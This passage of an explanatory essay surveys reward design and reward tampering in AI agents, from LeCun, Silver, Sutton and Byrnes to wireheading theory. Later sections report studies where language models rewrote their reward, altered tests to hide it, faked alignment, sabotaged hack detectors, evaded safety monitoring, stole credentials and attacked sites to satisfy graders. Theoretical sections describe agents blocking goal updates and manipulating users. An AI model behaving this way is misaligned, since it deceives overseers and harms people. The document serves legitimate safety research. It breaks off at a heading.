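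A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, accepts or rejects code by fixed rules. A proof checker such as Lean does the same for each step of a mathematical proof. These rules stay the same when the model changes, so He et al. expect such checks to support much longer training than confidence or voting can. The checks also need no answer key. For example, finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a program can test a proposed formula numerically at a few points.

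These checks can miss errors. Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing, and a valid proof is of little use if the formal statement doesn't express what people wanted to prove. Checks can also be combined with voting. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools to test the answers, so a wrong answer can lose the vote even if it is the most common one.

He and colleagues also tested whether a model can check its own answers when checking is much easier than solving. In the game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 62 from 5, 7 and 11 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 5 × 11 + 7 = 62. Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 such puzzles and judged their own solutions as correct or incorrect.

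Both models did much better than with an uncertainty reward. The accuracy of the verdicts dropped around step 200, apparently because the policy had started to exploit the judge, but it recovered and stayed above 50 per cent. Meanwhile, the share of puzzles the models actually solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60 to more than 80 per cent with either of two judging prompts. The base model of the same size succeeded with only one.

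He and colleagues classify this as an external reward because it relies on the gap between solving a problem and checking an answer. But the judgment still comes from the model's own weights, unlike a compiler's output. Arithmetic leaves little room for lenient grading, which may be why the judge recovered in Countdown but not in Dash and colleagues' unprotected run, where it had to assess many kinds of written instructions.

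## LeCun's built-in cost and the proposals of Silver and Sutton

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed building into the agent a cost function that stays fixed as the agent learns. In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a reward function that keeps changing in response to the user's feedback. Sutton has also designed an architecture called OaK, in which the agent is given its main reward but sets itself extra problems to practise on. All three are designs for future agents.

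### A machine that avoids discomfort

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of attempts just to learn to slow down for a bend. He argues that this is because people have a world model, which predicts what will happen next, so they know without trying it that the car would skid if they took the bend too fast. He wants machines to learn such a model largely by observation and to act on built-in objectives instead of external rewards.

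The proposed agent has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. An actor proposes actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those states. A configurator adjusts the other five modules for the task at hand.

"Cost" here means a reward with the sign reversed, with no separate budget. LeCun describes it as the agent's level of discomfort. For a state s it has two parts:

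C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC, the intrinsic cost, measures how bad the current state is. Engineers write it, and learning never changes it. TC, the trainable critic, predicts future intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost it recorded some steps later. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the critic's prediction and that cost.

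### One planning cycle

Suppose the parcel robot has this design, with an intrinsic cost of 1 for every step on which a parcel is waiting and 10 for every step with a flat battery. A parcel is waiting now and the battery is low.

1. The perception module estimates the state.
2. The actor proposes a plan, which is to deliver the parcel at once.
3. The world model predicts that the parcel will wait for one more step and arrive on the second, and that the battery will be flat on the third and fourth.
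4. The cost module adds up the predicted costs: 1 + 0 + 10 + 10 = 21.
5. The actor looks for a cheaper plan. Recharging for two steps and delivering the parcel on the fourth costs 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3.
6. The robot carries out only the first action of the cheaper plan and drives to the charger.
7. The memory stores the state and its costs for training the critic, and the cycle starts again.

The robot can learn that running its battery flat is bad without ever doing it, whereas an agent that learned only from the rewards it received would have to do it at least once.

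In step 5, the agent can calculate how a small change in an action, such as driving slightly slower, would change the total cost, because the world model and the cost module are differentiable. If the actions are separate choices, such as delivering or recharging, it can search through them instead. Control engineers call this kind of planning model-predictive control and have used predictive models this way since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost.

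The critic lets the robot plan fewer steps ahead. Without it, if the robot looked only two steps ahead, delivering would cost 1 and recharging would cost 2, so it would deliver and run its battery flat. Suppose the critic has learned that a nearly empty battery usually leads to a further cost of 20, and that a full battery with a parcel waiting usually leads to a further cost of 1. Adding the critic's prediction for the last state of each plan brings the totals back to 21 for delivering and 3 for recharging.

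Planning every movement would still be slow, and LeCun's agent can plan only one complex task at a time because it has only one world model. The agent therefore trains a policy to imitate the actions that planning produced. Once the policy is good enough, the agent can carry out a familiar task without planning.

### Why the intrinsic cost must stay fixed

According to LeCun, neither learning nor anyone outside the agent may modify the intrinsic cost module, to prevent "behavioral collapse" or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. If training could adjust the module to lower the agent's cost, the module could come to output 0 for every state, much as Dash and colleagues' judge came to approve almost everything.

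LeCun suggests many possible terms for the intrinsic cost. A robot might have an equivalent of pain, which would register excessive force, and of hunger, which would register low energy. Its cost might also fall when it has human company, receives praise or is near happy people, and rise when it holds a dangerous tool. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a penalty for violating hard-coded limits on behaviour. LeCun's case for safety rests largely on the intrinsic cost module, since it would contain the drives that make an agent treat people well, and the agent couldn't remove them through training.

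This protection is incomplete because the configurator sets the weight of each term, which lets the agent concentrate on different goals at different times. If the configurator cut the weight on collisions from 1 to 0.01, the robot would behave almost as if that term didn't exist. So if the configurator learns, it can change what the agent effectively tries to achieve, even though every term stays the same.

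### A score for human happiness

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody knows how to write the cost terms that matter most for safety, and that some of the other terms would make the agent harder to control. For example, a robot that dislikes having a low battery may realise that people could decide not to recharge it. It then has a reason to flatter them or to get control of a charger. Whatever an agent wants, it can usually get more of it by staying switched on and gaining resources, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

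Byrnes argues that leaving out hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't solve this, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. People feel hunger and curiosity too, and Byrnes thinks they can still be good colleagues because they have other motives, such as friendship and a wish to follow norms.

LeCun's paper describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether they are happy, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings. Engineers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost, where the pain rating raises the cost and the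 other four ratings lower it.

If the robot strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin, and they thanked it constantly, the scene could get top marks on the first four questions and the lowest possible mark for pain. Byrnes doesn't say that the robot would necessarily do this, but sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't do something similar.

Such a robot relies on two networks to judge situations unlike any in their training: the frozen network that scores human happiness and the critic that predicts future costs. The actor searches for plans with a low predicted cost, so it will tend to find plans that one of the networks wrongly scores as good. This makes occasional errors matter more than they might if they were random. In one of Byrnes's examples, a robot edits films of happy people and discovers a visual texture that gives the films an absurdly good score.

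A commenter correctly objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost doesn't take raw camera images as input. It takes the state that the perception module or world model produces. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the first network's errors but creates another difficulty, because those modules keep learning while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed.

Suppose a robot's world model represents the state as a list of numbers, and the twelfth happens to show whether anyone nearby is smiling. Engineers write a cost that falls when this number rises. After another month of training, the twelfth number shows how bright the room is instead. The cost function hasn't changed, but the robot now seeks bright rooms rather than smiling people.

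Engineers could freeze the part of the model that recognises smiles, but then it would never get better at recognising them. If they instead retrained the cost to keep up with the model, the cost would no longer be immutable. Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the model's high-level concepts change very little over any five-year period and separate networks translate its states into readable text. This might keep the cost meaningful, but it would sacrifice much of the agent's ability to form new concepts. (Brains face the same difficulty, which is why Byrnes thinks that the steering subsystem relies on learned predictors.)

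The objection shows that the meaning of a formula's inputs can change even when an engineer has fixed the formula itself. This doesn't prove that LeCun's design can't be made safe. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since some people are kind, but warns that it might require a human body and upbringing.

In a later published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares future AI systems to doctoral students whom a scientist supervises. Even if they are better at research than we are, he says, "we will still be their boss". But this assumes that the systems will accept direction, and Byrnes argues that nobody has yet written a cost function that would make them do so.

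### Rewards from heart rate and sleep

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Developers usually train language models on ratings from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton object that an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. A person can still provide a grounded reward, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good rather than judging the recipe.

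Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. This is good evidence that experience can take an agent far beyond its human examples. But a proof checker clearly shows whether each attempt succeeded, and most of what people want from an assistant can't be checked that way.

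Silver and Sutton accept that no single measurement would make an assistant do whatever its user wants. They therefore sketch a neural network as the reward function, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. The number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken when the user asks to get fitter, or be an exam result when the user asks to learn Spanish.

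Suppose the network uses this formula for fitness:

r = (fall in resting heart rate) + b × (extra hours of sleep) + (extra steps, in thousands)

The agent is choosing between two plans for the user, and the weight b on sleep starts at 1.

| Plan | Resting heart rate | Sleep per night | Steps per day | Reward if b = 1 | Reward if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training before dawn | 4 beats lower | 1 hour less | 6,000 more | 9 | 6 |
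| Evening walks and early nights | 2 beats lower | 1 hour more | 3,000 more | 6 | 9 |

The agent recommends training before dawn, and after two weeks the user reports being exhausted and dissatisfied. A second learning process uses this feedback to raise b to 4, and the agent switches to evening walks. It can now work for months on improving the measurements without asking the user to judge every recommendation. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can support a large amount of independent learning in this way.

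They call the arrangement bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise r. At the upper level, the reward network changes so that the resulting behaviour satisfies the user. Zheng and colleagues' Atari agents also had two levels, with the game's reward at the top. Those agents couldn't change how the game awarded points, but a health assistant talks to its user and can influence how satisfied the user says they are.

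### Can people correct the reward in time?

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their approach increases some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. But Silver and Sutton also expect the approach to have three safety benefits.

An agent that keeps learning can adjust to changes such as broken hardware or a pandemic, and can notice when its behaviour upsets people. Its reward function can adapt too. If an agent's goal is to make paperclips, signs of human concern could change that goal before the agent uses up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. For example, a drug designed with AI still needs trials that can't be finished overnight.

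They add that none of this guarantees perfect alignment. On a DeepMind podcast, Silver gave a similar account of the paperclip example. He said that making such systems safe would need an enormous amount of research and that he didn't "want to claim that we have the answers."

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future agents will probably learn from experience but thinks this plan for controlling them would fail. The agent could raise the user's step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, increase the user's sleep by drugging them, and improve their Spanish results by bribing the examiner. It would also have a reason to stop the user from switching it off or changing its goal.

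Including the user's feedback in the reward doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could increase its reward by manipulating the user or forcing them to give good ratings. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one could treat human feedback as the agent's overall reward, and Byrnes's objection applies directly to that version.

In the two-level version, the upper level might choose weights for 100 signals. Byrnes argues that a clever way of choosing doesn't help if every combination of weights rewards something dangerous, and calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Byrnes admits that the proposal is vague and that this may not be quite what Silver and Sutton have in mind.

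The upper level could select for deception without any planning by the agent. Suppose one set of weights produces an assistant that reports the user's progress honestly, and the user's average satisfaction is 7 out of 10. Another set gives some weight to how often the user opens the app, and the resulting assistant mentions only the good news. If satisfaction rises to 9, the upper level will keep the second set, even if the user's health is getting worse.

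Byrnes accepts that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error. Engineers who see a boat going round in circles can stop it, edit the reward and train it again, and Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. It would stop working once an agent could predict the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it was doing. The paperclip example therefore relies on people noticing the problem early and on the agent not preventing them from acting.

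Byrnes thinks developers might reduce the danger by limiting the agent to short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. But the agent would then lack the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Byrnes also predicts that such agents would be callous by default and cooperate only when it served their goals. Most people have innate social drives, and language models pick up much of their friendliness by imitating human text. An agent that learned from experience would lack both the drives and the imitation. If it saw a man queueing for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but it would have no motivation to follow the custom.

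It is hard to dispute that agents can exploit measured signals, since even simple ones do. The prediction that agents will be callous is less certain, because it concerns agents that don't exist yet. Silver and Sutton also expect these agents to learn "predominantly" from experience, which leaves room for some human data. It is unclear how much kindness an agent would retain if it started from human text and then trained for years on measured rewards.

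One commenter on Byrnes's post was more hopeful, arguing that an agent that games its rewards won't become very capable, so developers will have to solve the problem anyway. Byrnes replied that developers could wait for the results before giving any reward. For example, they could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars and reward it only once the money was in the bank and they had checked how it got there. That would be enough to make a profit until the agent could seize control of the reward, but not enough for safety research, where people can be convinced by a wrong answer and never find out.

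Sutton and Byrnes continued the argument on the social network X. Sutton is generally more relaxed about AI. He told a conference in Edmonton that people should approach it with courage and a sense of adventure, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*. He favours "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together for mutual benefit.

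In another talk, Sutton asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton, in their paper, reason about future agents' algorithms to predict what those agents will be able to do, and that one can reason about the agents' motives in the same way. Byrnes also doubts that mutual benefit is enough to secure cooperation. His example is European settlers, who could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans but gained more by taking their land and possessions.

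### Subproblems that the agent sets itself

OaK is short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door and stopping there. The knowledge is the agent's model of what each option leads to. Sutton's abstract for his NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture* describes a cycle of five steps, in which the agent

1. constructs a feature, meaning something it can detect about its situation;
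2. sets itself the subtask of attaining that feature;
3. learns an option that solves the subtask;
4. learns a model of the option's results;
5. uses the model to plan.

The parcel robot might learn to detect that it is next to the lift. It could then practise getting there from anywhere in the building, and later plan a delivery as "go to the lift, then up two floors" without working out every turn of its wheels. In a 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, he said that "each feature produces a sub problem" and that each sub problem produces an option.

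But the agent doesn't choose its main reward. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* lists Sutton's reward hypothesis as one of OaK's three principles. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), an earlier account of this research programme, the agent receives a reward at every time step and there are no special training periods.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the reward for a subtask could relate to the main one. Many earlier methods ignored the main reward while the agent worked on a subtask. For example, they might give −1 for every step until the agent reached a doorway. In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent still collects the main reward along the way. When it stops in state s, it also receives

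V(s) + (w̄ − w) x(s)

V(s) is the estimated value of that state for the main task, and x(s) is the strength of the feature there. The weight w is how much the feature currently contributes to the estimated value, and w̄ is one of the highest values w has had. The second term is therefore a bonus for reaching a feature that has sometimes been valuable. The lift may not be useful today, but a robot that has practised getting there will be ready when a parcel has to go upstairs. Without the bonus, the subtask would be almost identical to the main task, and the agent would probably learn nothing new from it.

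The first test used a grid of two rooms with a doorway between them. The agent received +1 for reaching a goal in the second room, with a discount factor of 0.99. The direct route to the doorway crossed a grey area where each step gave a reward of -1. The shortest-path option took this route, while the reward-respecting option went around the grey area. Adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster than using single moves alone, while adding the shortest-path option made it slower.

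The bonus has to be reasonably small. Suppose the detour reaches the doorway in twelve steps, while the shortcut takes eight but crosses three grey squares. With a bonus of 1, arriving four steps earlier adds only 0.99⁷ − 0.99¹¹, or about 0.04, while the grey squares subtract almost 3. With a bonus of 100, arriving earlier adds about 3.7, so the shortcut scores higher. In the experiment, the agent likewise took the detour with a bonus weight of 1 and the shortest path with a weight of 100.

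A badly chosen subtask does limited harm in this design. Subtask rewards influence which options the agent learns, but when it plans, it compares those options by how much of the main reward it expects them to bring. It can therefore ignore an option that it has practised but doesn't need. A curiosity bonus added to the task reward isn't kept separate in this way, so it can compete with the task directly. The safeguard depends on accurate predictions, because an option with an inaccurate model may look better than it is.

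In a larger grid with four rooms, where one move in three went in the wrong direction, planning was faster with reward-respecting options than with three other kinds. After longer planning, using only single moves did slightly better than using any of the four kinds of options, though Sutton and colleagues think this difference may not be meaningful. The slowest method, option-critic, also used only the main reward. It rarely learned four distinct, useful options, partly because it had no bonus for making them different.

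These experiments tested only part of OaK. Sutton and colleagues picked the doorways as features, whereas an OaK agent has to construct its own. They also ran the steps one after another, while OaK is supposed to run them all at once and keep learning throughout. They left both extensions to future work.

OaK also doesn't settle what the main reward should be. If that reward came from a fitness tracker, Byrnes's objections would apply in full, and an agent that was good at inventing useful subtasks would probably learn sooner to raise its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker.

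### From papers to companies

Each of the three researchers' programmes is now associated with a company. LeCun is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He told Manyika that he was devoting all his efforts to systems that find an abstract representation of what they observe and make predictions within it. Such systems correspond to the world model in his 2022 paper, where he called designing and training such models arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI. He still expects the field to need a few conceptual breakthroughs.

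He also described a form of curiosity that could be a built-in drive. An agent should estimate how reliable its predictions are, try actions whose results it is unsure about, and correct its model if it was wrong. He said babies do something similar when they keep throwing toys from a high chair to watch them fall. Such an agent would still have to avoid the noisy television problem, in which it fixates on random noise that it can never learn to predict.

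Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue learning from experience, and Oak Lab is named after Sutton's architecture. *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed by the investor Sequoia Capital, gives their target as a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. That target specifies how the machine should learn and how much power it may use, but not what it should be rewarded for.

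## Agents that can influence their own reward

Researchers call it reward tampering, or wireheading, when an agent changes the process that computes its reward instead of doing its task. An assistant does this if it attaches its user's step counter to a paint shaker, and the parcel robot does it if it uses its arm to make the battery gauge read 70 per cent. The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains through a wire.

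*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking that needs a different remedy. The boat in CoastRunners exploited a score that counted targets correctly, so its designers needed a better score. A better score doesn't help when an agent can tamper with how its reward is measured, so designers have to keep the agent from controlling the reward signal at all.

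### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would tamper if they could. Their agents are idealised versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. Nobody can build such an agent, but analysing one shows what behaviour an objective favours when the agent isn't held back by limited intelligence.

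They placed a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. On every step, the agent acts on the world and also sends the box a program d. If the world produces the observation oₑ, the agent observes

o = d(oₑ)

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever.

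The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), because even in a world without a box the reward can't exceed 1. The agent will therefore start using the box, at the latest, when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

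An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If the agent already earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91 per cent.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations also uses the box, to produce the observations that count as reaching the goal. An agent that seeks correct predictions programs the box to produce predictable observations, which is equivalent to staying in a dark room. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

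A reinforcement learning agent with a box isn't necessarily harmless, because it only has to fake the reward and can still see and reason about everything else. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box reports 1 on every step and only a change to the agent's code can lower its reward.

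### Judging a plan by the present reward function

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) distinguishes the reward that a judge gives from the reward that the agent observes. For example, a chess judge might give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent alters its sensor to always read 1, it observes a reward of 1 even when it loses.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that can rewrite the program that computes its reward. In one hypothetical example, an agent is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but finds that it can get more reward by changing the program and avoiding correction.

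Whether an agent would tamper with its reward program depends on how it compares plans. Suppose the program currently gives a reward of 1 for each diamond gathered. The agent could gather five diamonds, or it could rewrite the program to give 1,000 on every step and gather none. If it ranks plans by the reward it will receive, it will prefer rewriting. If it instead uses the current program to score each plan's predicted results, gathering scores 5 and rewriting scores 0, so it has no reason to tamper.

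But the same agent may resist legitimate changes. If its owners are about to update the program to reward rocks, today's program gives a future full of rocks a score of 0, so the agent does better by blocking the update. An agent that plans as if its program will never change has no motive to block the update, but it may start projects that it abandons halfway when the program changes.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. The agent then gains nothing by faking an observation, provided its model records that the observation is fake. Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

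### Steering what the reward will be

An agent with an accurate sensor and a program it can't edit may still influence its reward if it learns the reward function from people while it acts. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent what career to aim for and accepts the answer. The child will get a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function but only 1 under the doctor's, because banking is easier.

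Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask, and asks the mother. This learning process is riggable, meaning the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it should expect to end up with.

A riggable learning process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. She is then the worse choice for a future banker (9 instead of 10) and for a future doctor (0 instead of 1). The child asks her anyway, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

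Now suppose that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", so the child can't make either career more likely by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, that choice still decides the career.

That leaves room for manipulation, as another of their examples shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. Either way, the chance that it ends up being rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

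The stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable. Facts about the world then determine the right reward function, and the agent can only find out what those facts are. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum is over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can change what it learns about μ, but they have no effect on P(R | μ). The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree.

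Armstrong and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on a small grid. The money and the stethoscope are each one step away, in opposite directions. The father is close and the mother is further away. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent asks neither parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the reward functions for the two careers. A second agent, called the counterfactual agent, uses the answer the mother would give, whether or not it asks her. They treated her answer as the correct one.

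| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by its own count | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
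| Always the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because the banker's reward counts in full only after the agent hears it. In the second row, the agent avoids asking a question because it knows the answer would lead to less reward.

The counterfactual method works for other learning processes too. An agent told to maximise "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what people would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing one. But somebody has to define such an instruction precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The health assistant that Silver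 and Sutton describe relies on such a process, because its reward changes with its user's feedback.

### Do trained agents want reward?

Ring and Orseau's agent pursues reward because it is defined to. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the agents people train in practice usually won't. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one.

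Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Later the robot works out that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never reinforced thoughts about the button. A robot that cares about tidying could also foresee that pressing the button itself would train it to press the button instead of tidying.

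Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. If reward always follows putting rubbish in a bin, training selects just as strongly for agents that want rubbish in bins. Some algorithms have been proved to converge to the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume thorough exploration, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

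In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO and its simpler ancestor REINFORCE. These methods use reward to update the policy, but the policy need not represent reward at all. GRPO works the same way, so the argument appears to cover much of how language models are trained. But Turner had not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal. Turner also accepts that AIXI would wirehead, so the argument does not conflict with Ring and Orseau.

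In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano argues that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first strategy over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that even small differences between the reward and the task are enough for this. When people rate the results, an agent can almost always get a slightly higher rating by working out what the rater will like. The argument applies to policy-gradient methods if the agent is capable enough and training happens to reach such a strategy.

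Turner suggested that a clever agent might refuse a very rewarding blueberry because it foresaw that eating it would change its values. Jacob Cannell objected that agents that plan with a learned model, such as the game-playing program EfficientZero, would normally go for the blueberry, because an agent able to predict the change in its values can also predict the reward. This seems right for planners that rank actions by predicted reward. But they will tamper with their reward only if their model predicts that tampering will bring more of it, and a model trained on ordinary play may contain nothing about tampering.

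Byrnes takes a position in between, arguing that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. Early in training, reward and success usually go together, so the agent may come to want either. If it comes to want success and then learns how its training works, it may deliberately avoid experiences that would make it want reward instead.

One of Turner's premises may not hold for language models. The tidying robot had no thoughts about the button for training to reinforce, but a language model has already learned about graders, benchmarks and reinforcement learning from text before its own reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore reason about what the grader will reward on its first attempt at a task. Such reasoning has little advantage over simply doing the work if the tasks reward only real success, but if some of the checks are easy to fool, it can earn more reward, and the training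 update then strengthens it.

### Tampering and wider misbehaviour in language models

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on tasks they could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested the models in a situation that was not part of the training, where the models could edit a copy of the code that computed their reward. The models rewrote their reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 1 in 730, and in seven of those they also altered tests to cover it up. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts. Training on milder gaming had evidently led the models to tamper with their reward, though rarely.

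A second Anthropic study, from November 2025, used more realistic training. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding environments where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. In about 12 per cent of attempts at one task, it sabotaged code meant to detect reward hacking.

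Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting didn't stop it from cheating, but it reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewards were the same with and without this instruction, so pursuit of reward can't easily explain the difference. More likely, when cheating was forbidden, the model learned from its own cheating that it was the sort of system that breaks rules.

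Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable, to simulate a training run in which a company had made little effort to prevent cheating. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, was willing to tamper with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

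Some tests simulated recent security incidents. In one, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, moved through a cluster of computers, tried to fetch the answer key through Hugging Face and attempted to take over the grader. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared to be real and attacked it anyway. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

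Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and misbehaving brought no reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current task. They therefore say it seeks reward "on the episode", and warn that ordinary alignment tests would reveal little of the problem.

Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that a model pursued reward. A habit of special-casing tests would not by itself lead a model to steal credentials, and Hacker-Opus's written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. By Turner's definition, the model comes close to being a reward optimiser within a single task. But a high score is not quite the same as the reward that drives the training updates, and the model may have learned a very general habit of finding and satisfying whatever grades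 its work. To distinguish this habit from pursuit of reward, researchers could give a model two conflicting graders and tell it that only one affects its training.

The result also doesn't refute Turner, who allows that reward can become an agent's goal if training reinforces thoughts about getting it. Training in eighty environments that reward cheating is likely to reinforce such thoughts. The 2025 model fits "pursuit of reward" less well, since it also misbehaved where it had nothing to gain. The 2024 models tampered too rarely for their behavior to reveal much about their goals.

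Figures for released models are harder to interpret. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this Anthropic model from earlier in 2026 cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems under one condition and 20.0 per cent under another, the lowest rates of any model in the comparison. Cheating is the only way to pass an impossible problem, so a model that seeks reward and one that habitually forces tests to pass would behave alike. In two other cases, the model hacked a scoring system to make it always return perfect scores.

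Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking during training a plausible contributor to the recent security incidents. Anthropic investigated incidents involving its own production models in 2026 but could not identify a single root cause. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

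### An agent that protects its goals

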